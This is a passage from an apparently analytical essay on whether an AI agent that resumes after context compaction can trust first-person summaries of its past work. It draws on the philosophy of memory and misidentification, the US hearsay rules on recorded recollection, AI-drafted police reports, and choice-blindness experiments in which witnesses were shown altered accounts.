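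Coliva concludes that Evans is right about grounds and Shoemaker about presuppositions. In her view, Larry does not reason from the premise "I am the person whose past produced this memory", so this is not among his grounds. But he does presuppose that he is that person, since he could not rationally keep his belief after learning that he was not.

Morgan, in *Memory without identity*, rejects the compromise and defends full immunity. He compares Larry with someone who mistakes an itch for a pain, when another person's pain caused the itch. That person is wrong about their own state, and nobody would say that they detected a real pain and mistook its owner. Morgan thinks the same is true of Larry. He also points out that the doubt brings new information. If a surgeon tells Larry "you are not the person this memory came from", the remark implies that it came from somebody, so Larry's reason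 to think that somebody visited the building is then partly the surgeon's testimony.

The dispute about memory is still open, and *Memory-based reference and immunity to error through misidentification* (2024) mentions several new arguments on both sides. Summaries are an easier case. Suppose the payment agent notices that its summary mentions folders that do not exist on its machine and, without being told anything, begins to suspect that the summary belongs to another instance. It still has some reason to believe that an instance somewhere ran a migration test, because the statement comes from a writer who presumably had a log to go on. By Pryor's test, the agent's belief that it ran the migration test is therefore not immune to error through misidentification. Morgan's defence of memory doesn't help here, because the support for "somebody ran it" was in the text from the start.

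### Recalling somebody else's wink

James (2021) argues in *Immunity to error through misidentification and the functionalist, self-reflexive account of episodic memory* that ordinary memory is open to this error too, which would make its contrast with summaries less sharp. In an example from the cartoon *Bob's Burgers*, Gayle recalls a trip to New York on which the actress Delta Burke winked at her, but her sister Linda says that Burke winked at Linda. James supposes that Gayle is sincere and saw the wink, but that Linda is right. Gayle then remembers everything correctly except whom Burke winked at. James thinks such errors are familiar, and unsurprising given how often people rebuild their memories.

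James is arguing against Jordi Fernández, who holds that a memory represents one's own past perception, so nobody can misidentify themselves in memory unless the memory is inaccurate. Fernández therefore calls a judgement immune if it cannot go wrong through misidentification while the memory behind it is fully accurate. James replies that this makes memory immune by definition and gives Gayle no assurance. She can sensibly wonder whether it was Linda, whereas a person in pain cannot sensibly wonder whose pain it is.

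Fernández (2021), in *Defending functionalism and self-reference in memory*, says the answer depends on how Gayle pictures the scene. If Burke looks straight at her in her memory, the memory is inaccurate, because he was looking at Linda. If she pictures the scene from outside, with herself in it, Fernández thinks she isn't remembering at all, because perceiving a wink would not normally produce an image of oneself from across the street. He also defends the words "fully accurate". Without that requirement, he argues, denying that memory is immune would only amount to saying that memory is fallible, since someone who misremembers standing in front of a tree could always be wrong in a case where another person did stand there.

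Yet people seem to remember some events from the outside, in what psychologists call observer memories. Michaelian defends a simulation theory, on which remembering is a kind of imagining and needs no causal link to the original experience. He rejects Fernández's account of what memories represent and argues that, without it, an observer memory can be fully accurate and still lead someone into a false belief through misidentification. *Immunity to error through misidentification in observer memories* argues for a position between Michaelian's and Fernández's.

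A summary in the third person, such as "the assistant ran the migration test", resembles an observer memory, because the agent has to work out which participant it was. If the summary says "I" instead, the agent still has to do this, though the step is less visible. Fernández's definition could also be applied to summaries, so that one written with "I" is fully accurate only if its reader did the work. A summary that reached the wrong instance would then be inaccurate, and the reader would not have misidentified anyone, but the agent would have no more assurance than Gayle about who acted.

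### A patient whose memories did not feel like his own

In 2002 a car hit R.B., a 43-year-old design engineer, while he was cycling, and he suffered a head injury. Afterwards he could recall scenes from his earlier life at will, and other people confirmed that the events had happened, but the scenes did not feel like his. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) quotes his description of recalling a childhood day at the beach: "As if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation." He remembered studying with friends at MIT in the same detached way, though he felt that he "owned" the fact that he had a degree from there. Memories of events after the accident felt normal. The older ones came to feel like his one at a time, in no apparent order, and after about eight months all of them did.

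The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that nobody can remember an event without being convinced that they existed at the time. Klein and Nichols consider R.B. a counterexample. They propose that one process supplies the content of a memory and another marks it as one's own, and that the injury disrupted the second process. They also use the case to defend the idea of quasi-memory against the charge that it makes no sense.

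But R.B. did not misidentify anyone. He said that intellectually he never doubted that the events were part of his life, so he was right about who had been on the beach. If the description of his case is correct, it can show that a person can recall an event without feeling that it is their own, though not that everyone's memory works by attaching a mark. The description relies heavily on what R.B. said about his own experience, and the injury had also caused mild language difficulties and trouble with attention. His phrase "a scene of me" also suggests another reading, in which the memory still presented him as the child on the beach and he had lost only a feeling that usually goes with it. Klein and Nichols say that the nature of the deficit is unclear, as is the reason it affected only memories from before the accident.

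Nagel, in *Epistemic authority, episodic memory, and the sense of self*, notes that Klein found only three such cases in the literature. In one, from 1964, a man with recent amnesia answered detailed questions about his brother's death in a car accident about a year earlier. When the interviewer praised his memory, he looked puzzled and insisted that the interviewer had just told him about it. An agent that reads "I ran the migration test" may make the opposite mistake and treat testimony as its own memory.

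R.B. could remember scenes from his past but did not feel that they were his, whereas the resumed agent has no scene to remember, only the word "I" in a summary. Another patient Klein and Nichols mention may be a closer match. He had forgotten most of his past and relearned it from other people, and it felt to him like a set of stories they had told him. An agent that resumed with no summary would be more like their patient D.B., who could describe his own character but could not recall a single event from his life.

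Klein and Nichols suggest that the sense of being the same person may or may not be good evidence of identity, depending on what produces it. The same goes for the "I" in a summary. If the summarizer writes in the first person only because its instructions tell it to, the "I" would appear whether or not the agent reading it had done the work, so it is no evidence of continuity.

### Three false versions of "I ran the migration test"

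An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, another instance that works separately and reports back. Suppose the payment agent did this with the migration test, received the report "48 passed, 0 failed", and later wrote in its summary "I ran the migration test". This is acceptable in a loose sense, as when someone says they built a house although builders did the work. But it hides that the agent never saw the log. If the subagent tested an old version of the migration, the resumed agent will wrongly assume that it would have noticed. An agent could easily make this mistake because it ordered the test and the result is in its history, much as Gayle was there when Burke winked.

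Dana might also have run the test herself. She wrote "I ran the migration test and it passed", and the summarizer copied her sentence but not her name. Copying a sentence with "I" can make it false, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Test output such as "48 passed, 0 failed" doesn't have this problem. The summary no longer shows where the result came from, so the agent will treat a user's report as something it checked. It will also believe that two parties vouched for the release, the agent by testing and Dana by approving, when Dana did both and nobody else was in a position to notice if she tested the wrong version.

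Finally, a summary can be true in every line and still reach the wrong reader. Two instances might be repairing similar services, and a software fault might give one of them the other's summary. The writer did run a migration test, and it passed, but on another database. This is the error Shoemaker defined. The reader correctly learns that a particular instance ran the test, and its only mistake is taking itself to be that instance. The line about Dana is just as misleading, because she approved the other instance's release, not this one's.

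### Whether writing the summary oneself prevents the mistake

A self-written summary is not immune to any of these mistakes. When the acting instance writes "I ran the migration test", it is reading a transcript in which labels mark some of the turns as its own, and it can go wrong if the labels are wrong or if it overlooks them. (Whether models can tell their own turns from inserted ones without such help is a question for experiments.) When the agent later reads the line, it depends on an identity:

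$$\text{the writer ran the test}, \quad \text{the writer} = \text{me}, \quad \text{therefore I ran the test}.$$

This has the same form as Dana's mistake about the arm. If the agent wrote the summary and survives the compaction, the identity is true, but the agent's belief still depends on that identity.

A defender of the extended mind could object that an agent that uses its summary as Otto uses his notebook does not reason about a writer. Coliva's distinction would then apply, because the agent's belief would presuppose the identity instead of having it as one of its grounds. The agent would still be wrong if the presupposition were false, as Otto would be with the other patient's notebook.

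Authorship can make the mistake rarer. Let $w$ be the chance that the writer wrongly credits the test to the agent, and $d$ the chance that the software gives the summary to the wrong instance. If these are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - (1-w)(1-d).$$

An acting instance may have a lower $w$ than an outside summarizer, for example because its private reasoning shows that it delegated the test, but it has no influence on $d$. If $w$ falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent while $d$ stays at 1 per cent, the chance of a mistake falls from about 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. Software that records which instance ran each command might reduce $w$ further, whoever writes the summary.

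In a well-built system, both chances might be so low that the mistake never happens in practice. Agents would then have something like the de facto immunity that Shoemaker ascribes to memory, but because of the software, not because they wrote their own summaries. Aidan McGlynn, whose view Coliva and Palmira discuss, thinks that immunity is always a matter of degree, with some judgements about oneself merely safer than others. Coliva and Palmira object that this does not explain why a judgement should be safe about the person when it can still be wrong about the property. For summaries, the explanation is that a reliable label can guarantee who ran a command even if the writer misread the result.

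### Whom "I" refers to

In ordinary speech, "I" refers to whoever uses it. Applied strictly, this makes "I ran the migration test" false whenever an outside summarizer writes it, since the summarizer ran nothing. But people sometimes write "I" on behalf of others. A speechwriter who drafts "I grew up in Ohio" for a senator has made no claim about the speechwriter's own childhood. An outside summarizer arguably writes for the agent in the same way. "I" could then refer to the agent that will read the summary or to the agent whose history it describes. These are the same if the agent survives the compaction, but they may be different if it does not, or if the summary goes astray. Whether the line is true depends on the choice:

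| What happened | "I" is the writer | "I" is the reader | "I" is the agent whose history it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the test and wrote the summary | True | True if the same agent resumes | True |
| The agent ran the test and another model wrote the summary | False | True if the same agent resumes | True |
| A subagent ran the test and the agent wrote the summary | False, except loosely | False, except loosely | False, except loosely |
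| Dana ran the test and another model wrote the summary | False | False | False |
| Another instance ran the test and wrote the summary, which reached this agent by mistake | True | False | True |

Salje's discussion of Larry suggests that the ordinary meaning of "I" may not settle the matter. Philosophers widely agree that "I" in a thought refers to the thinker, but the thinker could be the person who has the thought in mind, the person whose brain sustains it, or the person whose mental life gave it its content. Salje argues that people never needed a more precise rule because in ordinary life these are all the same person. Larry has the thought in mind, but its content came from Earl, and it is unclear whose brain tissue is sustaining it. If "I" refers to Earl, "I was in the Sagrada Familia" is true even when Larry thinks it.

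The agent that has a summary in its context can easily be different from whatever produced the summary's content. After a compaction, the resumed agent has a sentence in its context, but the sentence's content came from the earlier agent's work and the summarizer's choice of words. The nearest equivalent of a brain is the set of weights, but all three may share the same weights with thousands of unrelated instances, so the weights don't identify any one of the three.

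Developers can settle who "I" refers to by telling the summarizer to use it only for actions of the agent whose history it is summarizing, and to name everyone else. An outside summarizer could then write "I" truthfully, and crediting the agent with Dana's test would plainly be an error. This convention would not help an agent that received another instance's summary, since each "I" in it would be true of the other instance. In that case, the summary would need something like a task number that the agent could compare with its own.

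The agent's own statements are less ambiguous. If it tells Dana "I ran the migration test", she will take "I" to mean the agent she is talking to, whatever the word meant in the summary. If it instead says that its summary records a passing test, she will know to ask who ran it.

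## How courts treat a written record that replaces memory

If the agent tells Dana that it has only a summary recording a passed test, she faces a problem that courts often face when a witness has forgotten an event and has only a written record of it. US federal law defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, because the person did not make the statement under oath, in front of the jury and subject to cross-examination.

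The U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) prints the federal hearsay rules with notes by the advisory committee that drafted them. According to the committee, testimony can go wrong in perception, memory or narration. The line about the migration test can go wrong in the same ways, because the agent may have misread the log, it no longer has the log to check, and the summary may describe the result badly. The rules don't cover a model's summary, since they define a statement as a person's assertion, but the reasons for them are still relevant to how far the agent may trust one.

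### What the witness has to establish

The closest hearsay exception is Federal Rule of Evidence 803(5), on recorded recollection. It requires that the witness once knew about the matter but now cannot recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately. The witness must also have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their memory, and the record must accurately reflect what they knew.

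Niehoff (2021), in *Recollections Refreshed and Recorded*, explains the rule with an accident in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A truck hit a car and drove away, and a cheerleading coach ran after it and read its number plate. Niehoff imagines that she wrote the number on a restaurant receipt but has forgotten it by the time the driver goes on trial. She can still testify that she saw the number and wrote it down correctly, so the receipt meets the conditions of the exception.

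The advisory committee concedes that requiring the witness to have forgotten doesn't make the record more accurate. It kept the requirement because lawyers, investigators and insurance adjusters might otherwise prepare careful statements for trial and offer them instead of the witness's own memory. The requirement that the record be made while events were fresh in the witness's mind has more to do with accuracy. The committee considers such a record inherently reliable if it reflects the events accurately, but it sets no time limit and leaves courts to decide how a witness can show freshness and accuracy.

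### Records that revive a memory

In another version of Niehoff's story, the coach looks at the receipt and remembers the number, partly because its first letters sound like "hit and run". She can then testify from memory, and the receipt is not evidence. The U.S. Code's *Rule 612. Writing Used to Refresh a Witness's Memory* gives the opposing party the right to inspect such a writing, question the witness about it and introduce the relevant parts. It doesn't matter who wrote it, because the evidence is the revived memory. Niehoff points out that even an object, such as a cheerleader's megaphone, could revive a witness's memory.

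Temple Law's *The Memory Disconnect* (2020) objects that nobody can tell whether a witness has remembered the event or is only repeating the document. There is less doubt about the payment agent, because its weights did not change while it worked and so hold no memory of the test for the summary to revive. If it reads the summary and tells Dana "yes, I remember running the test", it is repeating the document. It could open a saved log, but it would then be rereading the evidence rather than remembering the test. Recorded recollection is therefore the better comparison.

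### Records in someone else's handwriting

The version of Rule 803(5) that the Supreme Court sent to Congress did not mention who had to make the record. The House added the words "or adopted by the witness", and the Senate committee accepted them as a clarification. The Senate committee read the advisory committee's note as suggesting that what matters is "the accuracy of the memorandum rather than who made it". In its view, a witness who examined someone else's report and found it accurate has adopted it.

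According to Wex's *past recollection recorded* (2023), a federal appeals court held in *U.S. v. Mornan* that the witness must have made the record, or reviewed and adopted it, while the matter was fresh in their memory. Someone who first sees a colleague's notes after forgetting the event has no memory to check them against, even if they are willing to sign them.

Sometimes no single person can vouch for a whole record. In *Curtis v. Bradley*, an 1894 Supreme Court of Connecticut case, a builder named Plumb worked on Bradley's house while Curtis, a merchant, advanced the money. Every Saturday Plumb came to Curtis's store and told him which men had worked that week and for how long. Curtis wrote this down on slips and paid Plumb the total. When Bradley refused to repay the money, Curtis sued and offered the slips as evidence.

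Curtis wrote the slips without knowing himself how many hours anyone had worked. Plumb testified that he had known the figures to be correct and had reported them to Curtis, and Curtis testified that he had written down exactly what Plumb told him. Their combined testimony covered both the reporting and the writing, and the court admitted the slips. The Senate committee cited the case when it explained that Rule 803(5) should cover an employer dictating to a secretary and information passed along a chain of people.

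The Connecticut court also had to decide whether the slips could be evidence or whether a witness could only read them aloud. It reported that courts in England and Massachusetts excluded the paper, while those in New York admitted it. Courts that excluded the paper let the witness read it aloud, as though the witness still remembered what it recorded. The Connecticut court called this a "palpable fiction". It compared the slips to a plaster cast of a man's foot, which is evidence of the foot's size if witnesses can show that the cast was made properly.

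English practice at the time also allowed a witness to refresh their memory from another person's writing, if the witness had read it while the matter was fresh and had known then that it was correct. The court quoted this rule from Stephen's *Digest of Evidence*.

Under Rule 803(5), a party may read the record to the jury, but the jury receives the document only if the opposing party offers it. Niehoff traces this compromise to the courts' general preference for live testimony over written hearsay. He finds it bizarre, because the witness has no living memory of the matter, so the evidence can only be the document's content. A witness might also misread the document. One could defend the compromise by arguing that jurors might give too much weight to a document they can reread while deliberating. If that is a real danger, the payment agent is more exposed to it than any jury, since it processes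 its summary at every step.

### A witness who will not vouch

*Johnson v. State* (Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, 1998) concerned a murder in San Antonio. On the day of the killing, Reginald Taylor, aged 17, gave the police a detailed written statement describing how two men forced him and the victim into a car and shot the victim. At trial, Taylor recognized his signature and agreed that the matter had been fresher in his mind when he gave the statement, but he claimed to remember nothing else, including what he had told the police. The judge let the prosecution read the statement to the jury, which convicted Johnson, and he received a death sentence.

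The appeal court ordered a new trial. Nobody had established at the trial that Taylor saw the events firsthand, and he had never confirmed that the statement was true or that the police had recorded his words correctly. The statement ended with "I have read this statement and it is the truth", but the court held that "No statement should be allowed to verify itself". It was especially wary of phrases that police officers and lawyers routinely add.

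The court required little of a witness who had forgotten the recorded facts. Ideally, the witness remembers recording them correctly, or remembers reading the record earlier and finding it accurate. If not, it is enough for the witness to know that they habitually record such things accurately or check them. At the extreme, the witness may recognize their signature and say they would not have signed the record unless they believed it was true.

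In *Wood v. State*, a 1974 case that the court discussed, a witness could not remember a threat even after seeing her statement about it. But she testified that she had signed and sworn to the statement on the night of the crime, and that if it mentioned a threat, there had been one. She may have remembered no more about the threat than Taylor did about the killing, but she vouched for her statement, and that was a sufficient foundation. A statement that the witness denies or takes back does not qualify, according to the UNC School of Government's *Recorded Recollection [Rule 803(5)]* (2023).

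These requirements combine two ideas that philosophers tend to treat as rivals. The witness must have had the knowledge, as preservationists would expect. Someone must also give the court a present reason to trust the record, and Barnett thinks a reader of notes needs the same kind of reason.

### Applying the rule to the four authors

For the line "I ran the migration test and it passed", the comparison looks like this:

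| Author of the summary | Did the agent once know? | Did it make or adopt the line while the log was in view? | What could support the line's accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting instance | Yes, if it read the log | Yes, at the first compaction | Its record of accurate summaries |
| A separate call to the same model | Yes, if it read the log | Only if it reviewed the summary before losing the history | That review, or the model's record |
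| A different model | Yes, if it read the log | Only if it reviewed the summary before losing the history | That review, or the other model's record |
| Another instance that shared the work | Perhaps not, if the other instance ran the test | Only if it knew the result and reviewed the line | Separate support for the test report and for the writing |

The main difference is between summaries that the agent wrote or checked while it still had the full history in view and those it did not. An outside model's summary would do as well as a self-written one if the agent checked it this way, but in the usual design the agent never gets the chance. Developers could add a step in which the agent reads and corrects the draft. The payment agent could then restore Dana's condition that the backup must finish before the release, or add from its private reasoning that it tested only a small sample. This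 would require another pass over a long history, and it might achieve little if the agent approves whatever it reads. Experiments have found that people sometimes accept altered statements as their own.

Self-written summaries can fail the freshness test too. After ten compactions, the latest summary may be only a recent copy of an old note. If each of ten summaries preserves a given line correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the line survives all ten intact about 82 per cent of the time. An outside summary written from the log itself and checked by the agent would fit the rule better.

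If another instance ran the test and the payment agent wrote the summary, the situation resembles that of Plumb and Curtis. The agent can support the claim that it copied the report correctly, but only the other instance or its log can support the claim that the test passed. The advisory committee makes a similar point about a police report that contains a bystander's account. The officer's care in writing the account down does not make it reliable, because the bystander, unlike the officer, has no duty to be accurate.

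That example comes from the committee's discussion of business records, for which Rule 803(6) provides another exception. An organization can use a record that it made routinely, at or near the time, from information supplied by someone with knowledge, even if nobody remembers the individual entry. The committee attributes the reliability of such records to systematic checking, regular habits and businesses' dependence on them. A test log that software produces the same way on every run has some of these advantages, and a summary that copies the log's last line keeps more of them than one that rewords it.

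Dana's approval needs different treatment because it gives permission rather than reporting a fact that might be false. Saying certain words can change people's rights, and the committee notes that a statement offered only to show that someone made it is not hearsay. The agent therefore needs to know whether Dana approved the release, and in what words. A summary that drops her condition, "once the backup is done", misstates what she permitted.

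### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious missing safeguard is cross-examination. Even for a human witness, its value is doubtful once the witness has forgotten. This was one reason the advisory committee did not group recorded recollection with the prior statements of witnesses subject to cross-examination. *Confronting Memory Loss* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2020) discusses a related problem in criminal trials, where the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *California v. Green*, a witness named Porter had twice identified Green as his drug supplier, but at trial he said that he had taken LSD and could no longer separate fact from fantasy.

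Rothstein and Coleman consider it unsettled whether a defendant can properly confront a witness with such gaps, and in December 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases that could have clarified this. Yet lawyers could at least ask Porter about the drug, his earlier accounts and his reasons for giving them. Dana can question the resumed agent too, but if the log is gone, it can only answer questions about the test from the summary or by guessing. She would learn nothing about the test that she couldn't learn by reading the summary line herself.

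The resumed agent also has no memory of vouching for the line, so it cannot testify, as the coach could, that it wrote the number down correctly. Evidence of habit, such as the model's measured error rates, is still available. A cryptographic signature like the one in the AWS system cannot replace a witness's signature, which counts because the witness knows what they are willing to sign. If the summary contains the phrase "all results verified", the Texas court's objection applies directly.

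In court, a judge decides whether a jury may hear a record, and the jury weighs it against the other evidence, which in Johnson's trial included testimony from 26 prosecution witnesses. The agent has to decide for itself how much weight to give the line, often with nothing to compare it to. The residual exception to the hearsay rule is a more useful guide here. The Senate committee proposed it for trustworthy statements that fit no other exception, provided the party could not get better evidence through reasonable efforts. By that standard, an agent should not release the fix based on a summary when it could open the saved log in seconds. If no log exists and the test is impractical to repeat, the summary may be the best evidence available.

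Courts assume that a witness is the same person who once knew the facts. Whether a resumed agent is the same agent that read the log remains an open question. If it is not, it never knew the result, and Rule 803(5) would not fit even a summary that the earlier agent wrote. The summary might still deserve trust in the way a business record does, since business records remain useful after everyone who made them has left.

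### Police reports drafted by AI

Police officers in the United States already sign accounts that a language model wrote. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes how speech recognition transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript. The officer then has to review, edit and verify the draft. Axon launched one such product, Draft One, in April 2024, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell.

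Prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers all rely on police reports. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, writes that a police report is often the only official account of an incident and influences charges, detention before trial and plea bargains. When a model drafts the report, he worries about transcription errors, invented details and how the model fills gaps in the facts. A draft based on audio also omits whatever the officer saw or thought but did not say. Similarly, an outside summarizer without access to an agent's private reasoning misses whatever the agent thought but did not say.

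Evidence law does not rule out a police report merely because a machine drafted it. In criminal cases, the public-records exception to the hearsay rule, Federal Rule 803(8), does not cover what police officers observed, so a prosecutor will often need the officer's testimony. If the officer has forgotten the incident, the report might qualify as recorded recollection. The officer would have to testify that they reviewed it while their memory was fresh and that it was accurate.

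It is less certain whether officers review the drafts. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a September 2024 memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, about a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at a scene. The office stopped accepting narratives written with AI and warned that the consequences would be "devastating" if an officer testified to such an error. Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice* adds that some officers pasted AI drafts into reports they presented as their own writing, so even their chiefs did not know which reports a model had drafted. An officer who signs a pasted draft without reading it has not adopted it in the sense the Senate committee described.

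It can be hard to find out afterwards what the officer contributed to the report. The digital rights group EFF reported in July 2025 that Draft One erased the original draft once the officer exported the report. If the officer's testimony later contradicted the report, the officer could blame the software, and nobody could check that claim against the original draft.

California has addressed several of these problems in *Penal Code section 13663*, which the governor approved on 10 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Under the law, a report written partly or wholly with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps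 the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. No AI-assisted draft counts as the officer's statement except the signed final report.

The signature makes the officer responsible for the text but does not prove that the officer read it. An officer who has forgotten the incident could still tell a court that they would not have signed a false report. If a defence lawyer then showed that the final version was identical to the stored draft, including an obvious mistake, the court would have little reason to trust that assurance. Coleman (2026) argues more generally that confronting a human witness could limit prosecutors' power and help regulate the technology.

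Police departments can also test for careless approval before a case reaches court. The Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *AI police report writing ahead* (2025) describes a setting in Draft One that lets administrators insert obvious errors into drafts. Developers could run the same test on an agent that reviews externally written summaries. While the agent can still see the log, they might change "48 passed, 0 failed" to "45 passed, 3 failed" in a draft summary and count how often the agent corrects it.

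## Experiments on people with altered notes and shared accounts

Psychologists have run much the same test on people. They record a witness's account of an event, secretly change part of it, and return it as the original to see whether the witness objects. Some then ask about the event again to find out whether the altered account has changed the witness's memory.

The idea comes from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that what they receive is not what they chose. In an early experiment, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reports that people noticed only 26 per cent of these switches. Some said they had chosen the woman for her earrings, although the woman they had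 actually chosen wore none.

### Witnesses who read altered versions of their own answers

Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, showed university students a three-minute slideshow in which a man steals a woman's wallet. The students answered ten questions about it, such as how tall the thief was, on 15-point scales. After a break, they saw their answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points, so a student who had put the thief at 5 feet 10 inches might read 6 feet. Cochran told half the students that these answers were their own and the other half that they came from another participant. After another break, everyone answered the questions again.

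The analysis covered 165 students. They repeated their original answer to 59 per cent of the unaltered questions but 39 per cent of the altered ones. When an answer to an altered question changed, it moved towards the false version 82 per cent of the time. The average shift was about one point out of the four. Most students may have moved slightly, or a minority may have adopted the false answer completely.

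The two labels allow a rare direct comparison between people's own notes and someone else's. Students changed their answers more when they thought the altered answers were someone else's, but the difference was small, and it disappeared when Cochran counted only changes towards the false version. Cochran suggests that students who thought they were reading their own answers had an extra chance to notice something was wrong, because only they could object "I never said that".

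The supposed other participant was also unusually convincing, because their answers were the student's own with three changed. The two agreed on seven questions out of ten, including the first three that the student reviewed. One student remarked on the match. Notes from an ordinary stranger, who would disagree more often, might have had less influence.

In a second experiment, which Cochran, Loftus and two colleagues published in 2016, people watched a man steal a car stereo and then picked him out of six photographs. Later the experimenters showed some of them a different face from the line-up and asked them to explain their choice. Over half didn't notice the switch. When they saw the six photographs again, 54 per cent of those who had missed the switch chose a different face from the one they had first picked, compared with 13 per cent of those who had noticed it. The researchers called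 the effect memory blindness.

The gap between 54 and 13 per cent does not prove that noticing a switch protected people, because those who noticed may have had better memories to begin with. Forgetting also does not fully explain the failures. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* points out that people miss switches only minutes after choosing, and that in one field study those who noticed at once had not been more accurate in their original choice. An agent could likewise miss an error in a draft summary while the log that contradicts it is still in its context.

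Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, criticize the first of the 2016 experiments for not clearly measuring who had noticed the changes. They tested 54 people in person. Each participant watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping and marked on a line how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses". While the participants were busy, an experimenter peeled off a sticker that held some of their answers and marked different answers on the scale underneath. The changes averaged more than half the length of the line. An experimenter then discussed the answers with the participants and gave them a second questionnaire.

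People accepted 39 per cent of the altered answers. On the second questionnaire, 68 per cent of these moved in the direction of the alteration, while only 19 per cent of unaltered answers changed at all. The second questionnaire followed within minutes, so some people may have been standing by an answer they had just defended aloud. Stille and colleagues also counted a change from "no" to "don't know" as movement towards the alteration, which may reflect doubt more than a false memory.

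People corrected the other 61 per cent, but only eight of the 54 people suspected tampering. Others assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line, and one apologized for being sloppy. Even the corrections were imperfect, with 64 per cent falling on the altered side of the original mark. An agent reviewing a draft summary might likewise change "3 failed" back to "0 failed" and assume that the mistake was its own, in which case nobody would learn that the summarizer was unreliable.

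Stille and colleagues conclude that people may trust nobody more than themselves. Their experiment doesn't test this, because every participant believed the answers were their own. Cochran's comparison comes closest to testing it and, if anything, suggests the opposite.

### Noticing changes after minutes, days and a month

Ticking a scale takes little thought, so people may know a full account they wrote better than a rating they gave. *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) reports three experiments in which people watched a film of an assault and typed everything they remembered. An experimenter then secretly changed up to four details in the saved file. For example, an altered statement might have the attacker pushing the victim to the ground, when in the film he pushed her into a bus shelter. Later the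 participants read their statements and answered an interviewer's questions about them. After the interview, they learned from a questionnaire that some people's statements had been altered, and they answered whether theirs had been.

| Delay before rereading | People | Changes noticed while reading or in the interview | Changes noticed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 29 | 74% | 89% |
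| 48 hours | 40 | 75% | 88% |
| One month | 32 | 37% | 54% |

Part of the drop comes from a change in the materials. The month-long experiment replaced one of the altered details with a new one, about whether two friends walked or rode their bicycles away, and people noticed that alteration only 10 per cent of the time. But the drop remained when Sagana and colleagues looked only at the three details common to all the experiments. The samples were small and almost entirely students. The experiments tested only whether people noticed the alterations, so they cannot show whether the altered statements changed anyone's later memory.

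People rarely objected to genuine details, raising only 23 false alarms across all three experiments. Their original accounts were about 97 per cent accurate, and when the experimenters altered one of the few mistaken details, people objected to that change too. They were evidently comparing the text with what they believed, whether or not the belief was true. Likewise, if the payment agent had misread the log before compaction, it could review a summary that repeated the misreading and approve it, or object to one that corrected it.

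Sagana and colleagues describe two older experiments that are relevant to how such a review should work. In the first, by Christianson and colleagues, an experimenter made six changes while typing up a witness's account and then asked the witness to look for mistakes. Witnesses who read the account aloud caught 72 per cent of the changes, but those who heard the experimenter read it caught 15 per cent. In the second, by van Bergen and colleagues, detection fell from 55 per cent after a day to 27.5 per cent after two weeks, and people who distrusted their own memory accepted more false details.

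These rates give a rough idea of how much a review is worth. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the lines in a record are wrong, and a reader who still remembers the events rejects a fraction $d$ of the wrong lines and none of the correct ones. Among the lines the reader accepts, the share that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)}.$$

If one line in ten is wrong, a reader who catches 74 per cent of the errors leaves about 3 per cent of the lines wrong. After a month, when the catch rate is 37 per cent, more than 6 per cent stay wrong. If $d$ is zero, the review changes nothing. These results give some experimental support to the legal requirement that witnesses adopt a record while the matter is fresh in their memory, though readers miss some errors even then.

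In a criminal case in Oregon, a witness forgot even giving her statement. In August 2003 someone shot Norris and Sheryl Hilde at a campsite, and Norris died. Two days later, police put leading questions to Sheryl, who was on medication and could not speak because of a breathing tube. By the end she had identified the gunman as Samuel Lawson, a man she had seen at the campsite earlier. Some weeks later she did not remember the interview, but the police asked her to review her answers, and she came to believe them. At Lawson's trial she testified that she "always knew it was him". The jury convicted him in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. Cochran and colleagues interpret this as a real instance of memory blindness, but accept that nobody can be sure what happened in a single case.

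Hilde's position was close to that of an agent resuming from a summary, because she had no memory of the interview to compare with the record. Her answers were her own, but leading questions had shaped them. A compaction prompt with a heading such as "Tests passed" might similarly lead an agent to list something under it.

### Diaries with invented entries

Barclay and Wellman reported in 1986 that people often accept invented or altered diary entries as their own. To check this, Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg (1997), in *The Accuracy of Autobiographical Memory*, asked ten volunteers to write down daily events for a week. Four months later, the volunteers took a surprise test that mixed their real entries with several kinds of false ones. They accepted false entries fairly often, even without being pressured or repeatedly interviewed.

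Conway, Collins and colleagues (1996) report a more encouraging result in *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories*. Two people wrote down both true and false events and thoughts for five months, and seven months later they could tell the true entries from the false ones. The study can't settle much with only two diarists. But since they had written both kinds of entry, they could not have told them apart just by recognizing entries as their own. They needed some memory of what had happened, or at least of having made something up. They tended to remember true events as experiences, while true thoughts only felt familiar.

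An agent would probably find false entries in a summary hardest to catch when they describe what it thought. An event such as a test result leaves traces outside the agent, such as a log or a changed file, but a judgement like "the sample was large enough" may exist only in its reasoning.

### Hearing about the event from another witness

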